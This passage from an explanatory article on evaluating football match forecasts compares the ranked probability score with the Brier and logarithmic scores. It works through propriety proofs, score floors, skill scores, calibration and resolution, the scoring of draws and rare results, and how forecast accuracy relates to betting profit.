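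The reason takes only a few lines. Let s(p) be the score when the actual result had probability p, and let the true probabilities be q₁, q₂ and q₃. The expected score of a forecast is

q₁s(p₁) + q₂s(p₂) + q₃s(p₃)

For honest forecasts to score best on average, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities must gain nothing by moving a little probability from one result to another. This requires q × s′(q) to be the same for all three results, where s′ is the slope of s. Because this must hold for every set of true probabilities, q × s′(q) must be constant, so s must be a logarithmic function. With two outcomes, the condition only relates q to 1 − q, so other rules, such as squared error, also satisfy it.

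This derivation assumes that s is differentiable. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, credits the original proof to Shuford, Albert and Massengill and shows that the assumption is unnecessary. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives the corresponding result for continuous quantities. It supports a local rule, but acknowledges that the uniqueness result alone does not show that a rule should be local.

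A proper rule for football cannot be both local and sensitive to distance, because a local rule must give the forecasts for match 4 the same score, while a rule sensitive to distance must score them differently.

Over many matches, though, the logarithmic score does depend on the whole forecast. If the true probabilities of a home win, draw and away win are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) score the same after every home win but differently after draws and away wins. Their expected scores are 1.30 and 1.61 bits, respectively.

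Wheatcroft's argument for locality is that a home win gives little or no information about how probable the draw and the away win were. This is correct when we are choosing between two given forecasts. In match 4, both forecasts gave a home win a 60% chance, so a home win is no evidence for either over the other. In match 5, one forecast gave it 55% and the other 50%, so a home win is slight evidence for the first, which gets the worse RPS.

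When neither forecast is perfect, the result of a match can carry information about the results that did not happen. Suppose one side is stronger but nobody knows which, so that the true probabilities of a home win, draw and away win are equally likely to be (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) or (0.15, 0.25, 0.6). Before the match, an away win has a 37.5% chance. After a home win, the home side is four times as likely as the away side to be the stronger one, so in hindsight the chance of an away win falls to 24%, while that of a draw stays at 25%. This gives some support to the RPS's intuition that probability near the true result deserves credit, but it doesn't show that the RPS weighs the information correctly.

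Wheatcroft also argues that differences in average logarithmic score are easy to interpret. A lead of 0.1 bits, for example, means that one forecaster gave about 7% more probability to the actual results, on a geometric average. He knows of no comparable interpretation for the RPS. The pub calculation lets us read the RPS as an average avoidable cost, but only for users who fit its assumptions. His remaining evidence comes from simulations, in which the logarithmic score was quickest to identify a perfect forecaster.

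### The case for distance

Support for sensitivity to distance began in meteorology, with Murphy. Staël von Holstein also recommended it and proposed a family of strictly proper rules based on the RPS. In *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009) built further families of strictly proper rules that account for the order of the outcomes. These rules can also measure a forecast against a baseline, such as the outcomes' usual frequencies, instead of against equal probabilities. According to Wheatcroft, they recommended rules of this kind for football, among other uses.

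Giving credit for probability near the true result is easiest to justify where larger errors do more harm. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) treats sensitivity to distance as essential for software that grades medical images. For a patient with the mildest grade of a disease, a program that favours the most severe grade is worse than one that favours the next grade up.

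Someone who bets on the home side loses the whole stake whether the match ends in a draw or an away win. In league points, however, a draw falls between a win and a defeat, since a side gets 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a defeat. The home side's expected points are 3pH + pD, which equals twice the probability of winning plus the probability of avoiding defeat. The RPS scores the same two probabilities but weights them equally. For the away side the weights are reversed, so equal weights are a reasonable compromise between the two sides. People forecasting league tables therefore have a better reason to care about distance than people betting on single matches.

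### Are football results really ordered?

Hubáček, Šourek and Železný (2018), who won a 2017 forecasting competition scored by the RPS, raise a different doubt in *Learning to predict soccer results from relational data with gradient boosted trees*. They tried two ways of turning team data into probabilities. One model treated the results as points on a line, with 0 for a home defeat, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a home win. Its probabilities always rose or fell steadily from home defeat to home win, so the draw was never the least probable result. The other model treated the results as three unrelated classes.

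The model that ignored the order did better, with an average RPS in the English top division of 0.200, against 0.207 for the model that used the order. The better model made the draw the least probable result in about 30% of matches, and the bookmaker's odds did so in about 25%. Hubáček and colleagues therefore questioned whether probabilities should be monotone, and consequently whether the RPS is a suitable measure.

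They are right that the draw is usually the least probable of the three results in an even match. They point out that the number of possible draws grows much more slowly than the number of possible scores. If each side can score up to two goals, 3 of the 9 scores are draws, and if each can score up to five, 6 of the 36 are. They also mention that a side that is level may take risks because a draw earns two points fewer than a win.

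The conclusion about the RPS does not follow, because the score needs an order among the results, not a steady rise or fall in their probabilities. If the true probabilities are (0.38, 0.24, 0.38), a forecaster who states them has an expected RPS of 0.236, which is better than the 0.238 expected from the monotone forecast (0.38, 0.31, 0.31). The competition result is consistent with this, since a model that often broke the monotone pattern won under the RPS.

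The draw lies between a home win and an away win, but it can still be the least probable result because it covers only one goal difference, zero, while each side's win covers every margin from one goal upwards. Suppose the chances are 26% for a draw, 20% for each side to win by one goal and 17% for each to win by more. The draw is then more probable than any other single goal difference, yet the forecast for home win, draw and away win is (0.37, 0.26, 0.37).

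However, the range of winning margins weakens the argument that a draw is close to a win because one goal separates them. A 1–0 win is one goal from a draw and a 5–0 win is five, but the three-way RPS treats them as equally close. The results do have a real order, which Wheatcroft accepts, but the RPS represents the distances between them much more roughly.

### Football papers since Wheatcroft

Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point reply to Wheatcroft since the journal version of his paper appeared in 2021. Researchers who know of the dispute have tended to report more than one score. For example, *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026), which covers forecasts updated every minute during a match, uses the RPS as the standard football measure and adds the logarithmic score because of Wheatcroft's argument.

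*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of Italy's Serie A, uses the RPS as its main measure because match results have an order, and also reports the Brier and logarithmic scores. It argues that the RPS penalizes a confident home forecast more heavily after an away win than after a draw, while the Brier score does not. This is true of a forecast of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for home win, draw and away win, which has a Brier score of 1.46 after either a draw or an away win, but an RPS of 0.325 after a draw and 0.725 after an away win. However, most confident home forecasts give the draw a higher probability than the away win, so their Brier score is also worse after an away win. For (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), it is 1.365 after a draw and 1.565 after an away win. This difference arises because the forecast gave the away win a lower probability, as the Brier score does not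 account for the order of the results.

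## Why honest probabilities score best, and how low the score can go

The RPS is strictly proper, meaning that the true probabilities have a better expected score than any other forecast. For football, the proof takes only school algebra, because the score is the average of the squared errors in the home-win and away-win probabilities.

### The proof

Take the home win first. Its true probability is q, and the forecaster states p. The home side wins with probability q, and the squared error is then (1 − p)². It fails to win with probability 1 − q, and the squared error is then p². The expected squared error is therefore

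q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the forecaster cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the best p is the true probability q.

The same algebra applies to the away win. Averaging the two gives:

Expected RPS = ½[qH(1 − qH) + qA(1 − qA)] + ½[(pH − qH)² + (pA − qA)²]

The forecaster affects only the second half of this formula, which is zero only when the home-win and away-win probabilities are both correct. The draw probability is then correct too, because the three add up to 1.

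Nobody knows the true probabilities of a real match, but the algebra also holds if q stands for what the forecaster believes. Someone who believes (0.45, 0.27, 0.28) but announces (0.50, 0.22, 0.28) expects to score 0.00125 worse than if they had announced what they believe.

The first half of the formula is the floor, the expected score of a forecaster who states the true probabilities. The second half is the excess score. Waghmare and Ziegel call the floor the entropy and the excess the divergence, which are general names for these parts. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, derives the same two parts for the continuous version of the score, with integrals in place of sums.

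The overconfident forecaster from earlier states (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) when the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The lowest possible average score is ½(0.24 + 0.09) = 0.165. This forecaster's excess is ½(0.2² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.021, which gives an average score of 0.186.

### The excess under three rules

The Brier and logarithmic scores also have a floor and an excess. For the three-way Brier score, the excess is the sum of all three squared errors:

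(pH − qH)² + (pD − qD)² + (pA − qA)²

For the logarithmic score it is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

qH log₂(qH/pH) + qD log₂(qD/pD) + qA log₂(qA/pA)

If match results are reported with Roulston and Smith's codes, relative entropy is the average number of extra bits needed per match when the code is designed around the wrong probabilities.

Suppose the true probabilities are (0.45, 0.27, 0.28), and three forecasters each put ten percentage points in the wrong place.

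| Forecast | Mistake | RPS excess | Brier excess | Logarithmic excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.27, 0.18) | Away win to home win | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| (0.55, 0.17, 0.28) | Draw to home win | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) | Away win to draw | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

Because the RPS is sensitive to distance, moving probability two steps along the order adds twice as much to the expected penalty as moving it one step. The Brier score gives all three mistakes the same penalty. The logarithmic score depends on the ratio between the true and stated probabilities, so its penalty is largest for the third mistake, in which the forecaster cut the away win from 0.28 to 0.18 and added the ten points to another fairly unlikely result.

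The direction of an error can also matter. Machete proved that, for events with two outcomes, the less confident of two forecasts with equal and opposite errors gets a better logarithmic score on average, while both get the same average Brier score. Similarly, with three outcomes and true probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the forecasts (0.65, 0.3, 0.05) and (0.55, 0.3, 0.15) both have an RPS excess of 0.0025, but their logarithmic excesses are 0.031 and 0.017 bits.

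This is why strictly proper rules can disagree about imperfect forecasts. Strict propriety requires the excess to be zero at the truth and positive everywhere else, but it does not fix how fast the excess grows in each direction. The Brier excess equals twice the RPS excess plus the squared error in the draw probability, so the two rules can rank forecasters differently when one is better on wins and the other on draws.

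All strictly proper rules agree, however, when one forecaster makes the same mistakes as another but on a smaller scale. If the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), for example, every such rule gives a better expected score to (0.7, 0.225, 0.075) than to (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), whose errors are twice as large.

### How low the average can go

No forecaster can expect to average 0 unless the results are certain in advance. Most football matches have a floor far above that:

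| True probabilities | Floor | Expected RPS of the uniform forecast |
|---|---|---|
| (0.38, 0.24, 0.38) | 0.236 | 0.238 |
| (0.45, 0.27, 0.28) | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.184 | 0.236 |
| (0.80, 0.13, 0.07) | 0.113 | 0.256 |

In the second row, a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities still averages 0.2246, while one who knows nothing and gives each outcome a probability of one third averages about 0.233. Knowing the exact probabilities improves the score by only 0.008, on a scale that nominally runs from 0 to 1. In the last row, it improves the score by more than 0.14.

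The floor is highest, at 0.25, when a home win and an away win each have a 50% chance and a draw is impossible. The logarithmic score has its highest floor when all three results are equally likely. They differ because the RPS treats a home win and an away win as the two ends of a scale, so uncertainty between the ends raises the floor more than uncertainty that includes the middle.

An average RPS therefore depends heavily on the fixtures. Suppose a forecaster states (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) for matches whose true probabilities are (0.80, 0.13, 0.07). The forecaster underrates the favourite by 20 percentage points, yet the expected score is 0.136, much better than the 0.2246 of a perfect forecaster in the more even matches. If a league becomes more lopsided from one season to the next, its forecasters' averages will tend to improve even if their forecasting skill doesn't.

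Published averages show how large these differences can be. *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (Tsokos, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) compared several models on past matches from a collection of 52 leagues. The best model averaged 0.2073, and a baseline that used only which side was at home averaged 0.2242. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (Foulley, 2021) tested a fairly simple goals model on 384 group-stage matches in the Champions League, the main European club competition. Its figures for home and away wins correspond to an average RPS of 0.177. This is 0.03 below the best average in the first paper, a larger gap than the one between that paper's best model and its baseline. Champions League groups often pair rich clubs with much weaker ones, and strong favourites lower the floor, so the gap is not evidence that Foulley had the better model.

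The minimum expected score is unknown for real matches. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) points out that without the true distribution, we cannot know whether a forecaster has reached it.

Forecasters can, however, compare their actual average with the one they should expect if their own probabilities were right, which they calculate by putting each forecast into the floor formula in place of q. The overconfident forecaster above would expect 0.104 but average 0.186, and over many matches that gap is a clear sign that the probabilities are wrong. Agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence that the forecasts are good. In a league where half the matches have true probabilities of (0.45, 0.27, 0.28) and half (0.80, 0.13, 0.07), a forecaster who states the overall frequencies, (0.625, 0.20, 0.175), for every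 match would both expect and average 0.189. A forecaster who could tell the two kinds of match apart would average 0.169.

### Skill scores

The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average RPS to that of a reference forecast for the same matches. A skill of 0 means the forecaster did as well as the reference, and a negative skill means the forecaster did worse. The maximum is 1, which would require an average RPS of 0. With the figures from Tsokos and colleagues, the best model has a skill of 1 − 0.2073/0.2242, or 7.5%, against the home-advantage baseline.

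An analyst comparing a forecast with the uniform forecast has to average the scores before dividing them. If the analyst instead calculates a ratio for each match and averages the ratios, draws count two and a half times as much as wins, because the uniform forecast scores 0.111 after a draw and 0.278 after a win. The averaged ratio is not a proper score. If the true probabilities are (0.45, 0.27, 0.28), the forecast with the best expected ratio is about (0.32, 0.48, 0.20).

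Skill scores still depend on the fixtures. A forecaster who always gives the true probabilities has a skill of only 3.5% against the uniform forecast when those probabilities are (0.45, 0.27, 0.28) in every match, and 56% when they are (0.80, 0.13, 0.07). A modest skill score in an even league may therefore be close to the best possible.

The choice of reference matters just as much. Siegert argues in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* that the reference should be the forecast people would use if the one under test were unavailable, and that long-run averages are often too weak. His example is a set of forecasts of European summer temperatures over 27 years, scored by the continuous version of the RPS. The forecasts had an average score of 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.215 for the historical distribution of temperatures and 0.179 for a simple forecast based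 on the previous summer. Using the simple forecast as the reference instead of the historical distribution cuts the skill from 36% to 23%. In football, bookmaker-implied probabilities are the obvious stronger reference.

### Skill scores and small ensembles

Estimating probabilities from only a few simulations adds random error, which makes the RPS worse, as the earlier calculation with ten simulations showed. In *On the effect of ensemble size*, Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) calculate the effect for ensemble weather forecasts. If the model's underlying probabilities are well calibrated and the m runs are independent, the expected score is (m + 1)/m times what it would be with unlimited runs.

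A reference forecast that uses exact long-run frequencies does not incur this penalty, so the comparison is biased against the ensemble. *The discrete Brier and ranked probability skill scores* (Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller, 2007) demonstrates the bias with an ensemble of random numbers that contain no information about the weather. Its skill should be zero, but its expected skill is −1/m with m runs, or −10% with ten. A football model with a true skill of 8% would score about −1% if it simulated each match only ten times.

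Weigel and colleagues recommend correcting the reference score by adding the penalty for a random ensemble of the same size. Another option is to subtract the penalty from the forecaster's score. For football, the amount to subtract from each match's RPS is ½[pH(1 − pH) + pA(1 − pA)]/(m − 1), where pH and pA are the proportions of home and away wins in m simulations. If ten simulations produce six home wins, three draws and one away win, the correction is 0.018. With only one simulation, the formula divides by zero, so this correction is impossible.

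The uncorrected score can also favour models that draw outcomes with the wrong probabilities. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives the example of an event with a one-in-four chance, such as an away win. A model that makes a single random draw with the right probability averages a squared error of 3/8, while a model that always says the event won't happen averages 1/4. Even with eight draws per forecast, the score favours a model that draws with a probability of 0.21 over one that draws with the correct 0.25. This does not contradict strict propriety, because the model's own probability would score best if the modeller could state it, but a few draws give only a noisy estimate of it.

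For most football models the problem is small, though not always negligible. The best model in the comparison by Tsokos and colleagues used 1,000 simulations per match, which adds about 0.0002 to its average score. Its lead over the next model was 0.0006.

### Calibration and resolution

Two forecasters can have the same average RPS for different reasons. One's probabilities may not match how often things happen, while the other's may match but be uninformative. Splitting the average score into parts measures the two faults separately. Murphy published this split for the Brier score in 1973, and it also applies to the RPS, which averages the Brier scores of two yes-or-no questions.

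Suppose a forecaster covers 100 matches and gives the home side a 70% chance in 50 of them and a 30% chance in the other 50. The home side wins 30 matches in the first group and 15 in the second, so the actual frequencies are 60% and 30%. Over all 100 matches the frequency is 45%. The average squared error on the home win is 0.23, and it has three parts:

- Uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. This is the score of someone who says 45% every time.
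- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Both gaps are 0.15, so resolution is 0.0225. It lowers the score.
- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the group's frequency. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.005. It raises the score.

The total is 0.2475 − 0.0225 + 0.005 = 0.23. The away-win question splits in the same way, and averaging the two splits term by term gives the split of the RPS. The three-way Brier score needs a third split, for the draw.

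Siegert shows a simpler way to get the same numbers, which is to replace each stated probability with the frequency in its group, here 60% and 30%, and score these corrected forecasts. They average 0.225. The original score is 0.005 higher, which is the calibration error, and the score for saying 45% every time is 0.0225 higher, which is the resolution. A forecaster can reduce calibration error by adjusting the stated probabilities after studying past results, but can improve resolution only with information that separates one match from another.

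The uncertainty term is unavoidable only for a forecaster who cannot tell matches apart. The term is higher than the floor whenever the true probabilities vary from match to match. In the league with two kinds of match, uncertainty is 0.189 and the floor is 0.169. The difference, 0.021 when calculated from unrounded values, is the resolution of a forecaster who always knows the true probabilities.

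Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits into these parts. He also showed that if one forecaster's information is enough to reproduce another's forecasts, with random noise added where necessary, the first has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. So if two calibrated forecasters use the same team ratings and one also uses injury news, the better-informed one will have an expected score at least as good as the other's, whichever strictly proper score is used. Scores can still disagree about which forecaster is better when each knows something the other does not, or when one is poorly calibrated.

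Foulley split the Brier scores for home wins, draws and away wins in his Champions League matches. Averaging his home-win and away-win figures gives the split of the RPS:

| Part | Home win | Away win | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.2458 | 0.2158 | 0.2308 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0.0644 | 0.0505 | 0.0574 |
| Calibration error (added) | 0.0035 | 0.0047 | 0.0041 |
| Average score | 0.1849 | 0.1700 | 0.1775 |

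The model's skill relative to always forecasting the overall frequencies is its resolution minus its calibration error, divided by the uncertainty, which comes to 23%. Almost all of the difference between the model's RPS and the uncertainty term comes from resolution. Perfect recalibration would have lowered the RPS by only about 0.004.

That figure also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. The 384 matches had 377 different forecasts, so Foulley had to group similar probabilities together. The calibration error in the RPS was 0.0041 when the groups covered equal ranges of probability, 0.0030 when they held equal numbers of forecasts and 0.0097 when an algorithm chose them. Chance also inflates the error, because the observed frequency in a small group rarely matches the forecast probability, even when that probability is correct. With ten groups and 384 matches, a perfectly calibrated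 forecaster would show an error of roughly 0.005 on the home win. Foulley's overall test found no significant miscalibration for home or away wins, although a separate regression suggested that the model overestimated home sides' chances by about five percentage points on average.

Treating the two questions separately can hide errors. The forecasts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) fall in the same group for the home win, so if home wins are more common than forecast in matches with the first and less common in matches with the second, the errors can cancel. Bröcker's split avoids this by grouping only matches with identical forecasts for all three results, but football data rarely contain enough such matches.

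## Draws, unlikely results and betting profit

Because the RPS is strictly proper, any error in the forecast probabilities worsens the score on average, but the penalty is small for errors about draws and very unlikely results. The RPS also takes no account of bookmakers' odds, so a forecaster with a better score does not always make more money from betting.

### Draws

After a draw, the RPS is ½(pH² + pA²), which favours an even split between the two sides. That preference can outweigh a lower draw probability, as these forecasts for a drawn match show:

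| Forecast | RPS | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One third each | 0.111 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.185 | 0.86 | 1.74 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.160 | 0.96 | 2.32 |

The forecast (0.5, 0.5, 0) gave the draw a 50% chance but has a worse RPS than the uniform forecast, because the square of one 0.5 error is larger than the sum of the squares of two errors of one third. A forecaster who rules out the away win needs to give the draw about a 53% chance to match the uniform forecast. The Brier and logarithmic scores rank all four forecasts by their draw probability.

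This is the score for one result, and the average can look quite different. If (0.5, 0.5, 0) were the true probabilities, that forecast would average 0.125 and the uniform forecast 0.194. But the light treatment of draws does not disappear in the average. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.45, 0.27, 0.28) and two forecasters are wrong in different ways:

| Forecast | RPS excess | Brier excess | Logarithmic excess |
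|---|---|---|---|
| X: (0.50, 0.17, 0.33) | 0.0025 | 0.0150 | 0.045 |
| Y: (0.39, 0.27, 0.34) | 0.0036 | 0.0072 | 0.014 |

Forecaster X underrates the draw by ten percentage points. Forecaster Y gives the draw its correct probability, but underrates the home win by six points and overrates the away win by six. X has the better RPS, while Y does better on the other two scores by a wide margin.

This happens because the RPS scores two probabilities, that the home side wins and that it avoids defeat. X is five points too high on the home win (0.50 against 0.45) and five points too low on avoiding defeat (0.67 against 0.72). Y is six points too low on both. The draw probability is the second minus the first, so X's errors combine to make its draw probability ten points too low, while Y's cancel out. The RPS penalises the error in each of the two probabilities but not the error in their difference.

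A forecaster who moves probability d from the draw and splits it equally between the two sides has an RPS excess of d²/4. Moving e from one side to the other gives an excess of e². Taking ten percentage points from the draw in this way therefore gives the same excess as moving five points between the sides. Under the Brier score, which adds the squared error on the draw, it gives the same excess as moving 8.7 points between the sides.

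Whether X should score better than Y depends on what the forecast is for. The home side's expected league points are 1.62 under the true probabilities, 1.67 under X and 1.44 under Y. X is also closer for the away side, so it would be better for simulating a league table, but Y would be much better for betting on draws or pricing them.

The RPS still rewards an honest draw probability on average. If X moves five points from each side back to the draw, the expected score improves by 0.0025. But the reward is small. Understating the draw by five points in every match, with the surplus shared equally between the two sides, worsens the expected score by only 0.0006, which equals the best model's lead over the next one in the comparison by Tsokos and colleagues.

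An error in the draw probability can have little effect on the RPS. In *Forecasting Soccer Matches through Distributions*, Mendes-Neves, Baghoussi and colleagues (2025) simulated the number and quality of each side's shots, then searched for the adjustment to each result's likelihood that gave the best RPS. For the draw, this was a 27% increase, which they took as a sign of systematic bias, but it improved the RPS only marginally. The formula gives a similarly small effect. Raising the draw by 27% turns (0.45, 0.25, 0.30) into roughly (0.42, 0.30, 0.28) after rescaling, and if the new forecast is the true one, the old one has an excess of only 0.0006.

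The Brier score can also favour a forecast that gave the actual result a lower probability. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an article on prediction tournaments, gives the example of an imaginary match in which Brazil beats Ghana. A forecast that gave Brazil 50% gets a better Brier score than one that gave it 55%, because they divided the remaining probability differently. The same happens with the forecasts (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.55, 0.45, 0) after a home win, where the Brier scores are 0.375 and 0.405. In this second example, the RPS and the logarithmic score both favour the forecast with 55%.

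In the doctoral thesis *Sport prediction market modeling with portfolio optimization*, Hubáček (2024) objects to using the RPS as the only measure in games where draws are uncommon. This claim is narrower than the earlier doubt about whether the RPS suits football at all, and the X and Y example supports it. Reporting the squared error on the draw alongside the RPS would reveal X's mistake.

### Unlikely results

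Suppose a strong home favourite loses. One forecaster gave probabilities of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) for a home win, draw and away win. Another gave (0.90, 0.099, 0.001), which assigns the away win a tenth of the probability. Their RPS values are 0.895 and 0.904, a difference of about 0.009. Their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 10.0 bits, a difference of about 3.3 bits. A third forecaster who gave (0.90, 0.10, 0) would get an RPS of 0.905 and an infinite logarithmic score.

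Comparing probabilities by difference or by ratio gives similar results near 50%, but near zero two probabilities can have a large ratio and still differ very little. If the true probabilities are (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), a forecaster who gives the away win 0.001 has an RPS excess of only 0.00004, too small to detect in any realistic number of matches. The logarithmic excess is 0.021 bits, almost half of X's excess from getting the draw wrong by ten percentage points.

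Suppose the pubs in the earlier cost argument need extra staff only if the away side wins. With a forecast of 1%, a pub hires if its ratio of staff cost to lost trade is below 0.01, and with a forecast of 0.1% it hires only if the ratio is below 0.001. If the ratios are spread evenly, 0.9% of pubs fall between these two limits, and under the lower forecast each of them loses nearly all the trade at stake when the away side wins. The average loss over all pubs is 0.009, which is the gap in the RPS. With the weights that produce the logarithmic score, pubs with tiny ratios count so heavily that the same change in forecast worsens the score by 3.3 bits.

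A bounded penalty suits people whose decisions rarely depend on very small probabilities and whose loss from a single surprise is capped. It also limits how much one match can distort a comparison. A model that simulates a match 1,000 times may produce no away wins, giving a probability of zero to a result that everyone knows is possible. Roulston and Smith suggest adding one imaginary simulation and splitting it equally between the outcomes. The probability then becomes about 0.0003, and an away win would give a logarithmic score of 11.6 bits. Over a 380-match season, that match alone would still add 0.03 bits to the average, as much as the difference between X and Y. One match can never add more than 1/380, or 0.0026, to the average RPS.

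For other users, the bound is a drawback. A bookmaker who thinks an away win has a 0.1% chance might offer odds of 1,000. If the chance is really 1%, the bookmaker pays out £10 on average for every £1 staked. This problem arises more often in forecasts made during matches, because a side two goals down in the last minutes has a very small chance of winning. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* plots the logarithmic score of its forecasts for every minute up to the final whistle.

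The bound also lets a forecaster recover after giving zero probability to an outcome that occurs. Wheatcroft shows this with the forecasts (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0). Under the RPS, the forecaster who was certain of a home win scores 0.095 worse than the other when the match is drawn, but 0.005 better with each home win. Nineteen home wins cancel the draw, and a twentieth puts the certain forecaster ahead. The same holds for the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, a single draw gives the certain forecaster an infinite penalty, which no number of home wins can offset.

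### What makes a bet profitable

The average return on a £1 bet is the ratio of the result's true probability to its odds-implied probability, with the bookmaker's margin left in. Bettors do not know the true probability, so they look for results where their own forecast is higher than the implied one. Here are two bets that both look worthwhile to the forecaster and both lose money:

| Result | True probability | Odds | Forecast | Expected by forecaster | Actual average return | RPS excess from the error |
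|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away win | 0.05 | 16 | 0.07 | £1.12 | £0.80 | 0.0002 |
| Home win | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.64 | £1.02 | £0.96 | 0.0008 |

The error on the home win adds four times as much to the RPS, but the bet on the away win loses five times as much money.

The logarithmic score's connection with betting goes back to John Kelly's work in 1956. Suppose a bookmaker with probabilities g offers odds of 1/g, with no margin, and a gambler divides the whole bankroll between the three results in proportion to the forecast f. If result i occurs, the gambler's money is multiplied by fᵢ/gᵢ. The logarithm of that ratio is the bookmaker's logarithmic score minus the gambler's. Over many matches, the bankroll grows at a rate equal to the difference between their average scores, in doublings per match. As Roulston and Smith put it, a gambler betting this way can expect to make money only with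 lower ignorance (their name for the logarithmic score) than the house.

Suppose a bookmaker sets odds from forecast X and a gambler bets according to forecast Y. A home win multiplies the gambler's money by 0.78, a draw by 1.59 and an away win by 1.03. Under the true probabilities, the gambler's bankroll grows by 0.031 doublings per match, or about 2.2%, and doubles roughly every 32 matches. The bookmaker has the better expected RPS but loses money steadily, mostly because X's odds on the draw are far too generous. Roulston and Smith had already made this point about bookmakers who choose a model by its Brier score.

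If the bookmaker shortens all the odds by a 5% margin, the gambler loses 0.07 doublings per match, which is more than the advantage of Y over X. The gambler can reduce this loss by keeping some money back and betting only on the draw, where the odds are still too high.

The same arithmetic applies to real forecasts. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* reports average logarithmic scores, in natural logarithms, of 0.9858 for its goals model and 0.9620 for the bookmaker's closing odds with the margin removed. A gambler who split the whole bankroll across the three results in proportion to the model's probabilities, at those margin-free odds, would lose half of it about every 29 matches.

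### How a worse forecast can make money

The link between the logarithmic score and profit holds only for people who bet in proportion to their forecasts. Hubáček gives an example of a result with a true probability of 0.6. The bookmaker estimates it at 0.5 and offers odds of 2, while the bettor estimates it at 0.9, which is much less accurate. A £1 bet still returns £1.20 on average. The bettor wrongly expects £1.80 but is right that the odds are too high.

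If the same bettor put 90% of the bankroll on this result and 10% on its opposite, as the proportional rule requires, the bankroll would shrink by about a quarter per bet. A small fixed stake makes the bad forecast profitable because the size of the error no longer affects the size of the bet.

A bettor needs to be on the right side of the bookmaker's probability, which means judging correctly whether the true probability is above or below it. Bettors also have what Hubáček calls the market taker's advantage: the bookmaker must offer a price on everything, but the bettor chooses which prices to accept. Suppose the true probability, the bookmaker's estimate and the bettor's estimate are three independent random numbers drawn from the same distribution, so that neither party knows anything. The bettor would still pick the profitable side two times out of three, because the three numbers have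 six equally likely orders and the bettor is wrong only in the two where the bookmaker's number lies between the other two. Real bookmakers are much better informed than this, so the example illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of anyone's profits.

Two forecasters with equal scores can therefore earn very different amounts from betting. In another of Hubáček's examples, two results are equally likely, but the bookmaker gives them probabilities of 30% and 70%. A bettor who agrees with the bookmaker finds nothing to bet on. A bettor who gives them 70% and 30% is equally far from the true probabilities on every standard measure, but bets on the first result at odds of 3.33 and makes an average profit of about 67% on a fixed stake.

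Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, turned this into a way of training models. Ordinary training minimises the squared gap between the model's probability t and the true value r. Their approach also penalises errors in the same direction as those of the bookmaker's probability m. A formula in Hubáček's thesis has this form, with a weight γ that sets how much the second term counts:

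(t − r)² + γ(t − r)(m − r)

If the home side's true chance in a two-outcome match is 0.60 and the bookmaker's estimate is 0.55, forecasts of 0.50 and 0.70 have the same squared error, 0.01. With γ = 1, however, the penalty is 0.015 for the 0.50 forecast and 0.005 for the 0.70 forecast. A bettor using the 0.70 forecast would back the home side and earn an average of about 9% per bet before any bookmaker's margin, while one using the 0.50 forecast would back the away side and lose about 11%.

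Hubáček and Šír proved that systematic profit is possible with a model less accurate than the market, and tested the method on real market data. The thesis reports profits from the method in experiments on American professional basketball, where each match has two outcomes. Hubáček also warns that the method is unsuitable for a forecaster who already beats the market, since making a superior model disagree with the bookmaker can reduce its profits. The argument applies to the RPS and to any other score that compares forecasts only with results, because such scores don't measure what the bookmaker has already got right.

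### Accuracy and profit in football studies

In *Dolores*, Constantinou (2018) tested the betting returns of a model that came second in an international competition scored by the RPS. He simulated £1 bets in 21 European leagues from the 2010/11 season to March 2017, using the best odds on offer. The model placed a bet when its probability exceeded the bookmaker's by at least eight percentage points. It staked £12,100 and got back £12,069.65, a loss of 0.25%. The return was +1.09% in top divisions and −1.57% in lower ones.

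| League | Model's average RPS | Bets | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, top division | 0.187 | 556 | −4.5% |
| Spain, top division | 0.190 | 667 | +11.5% |
| England, Premier League | 0.203 | 686 | +20.1% |
| England, second tier | 0.215 | 750 | −12.6% |
| Scotland, fourth tier | 0.236 | 225 | +19.7% |

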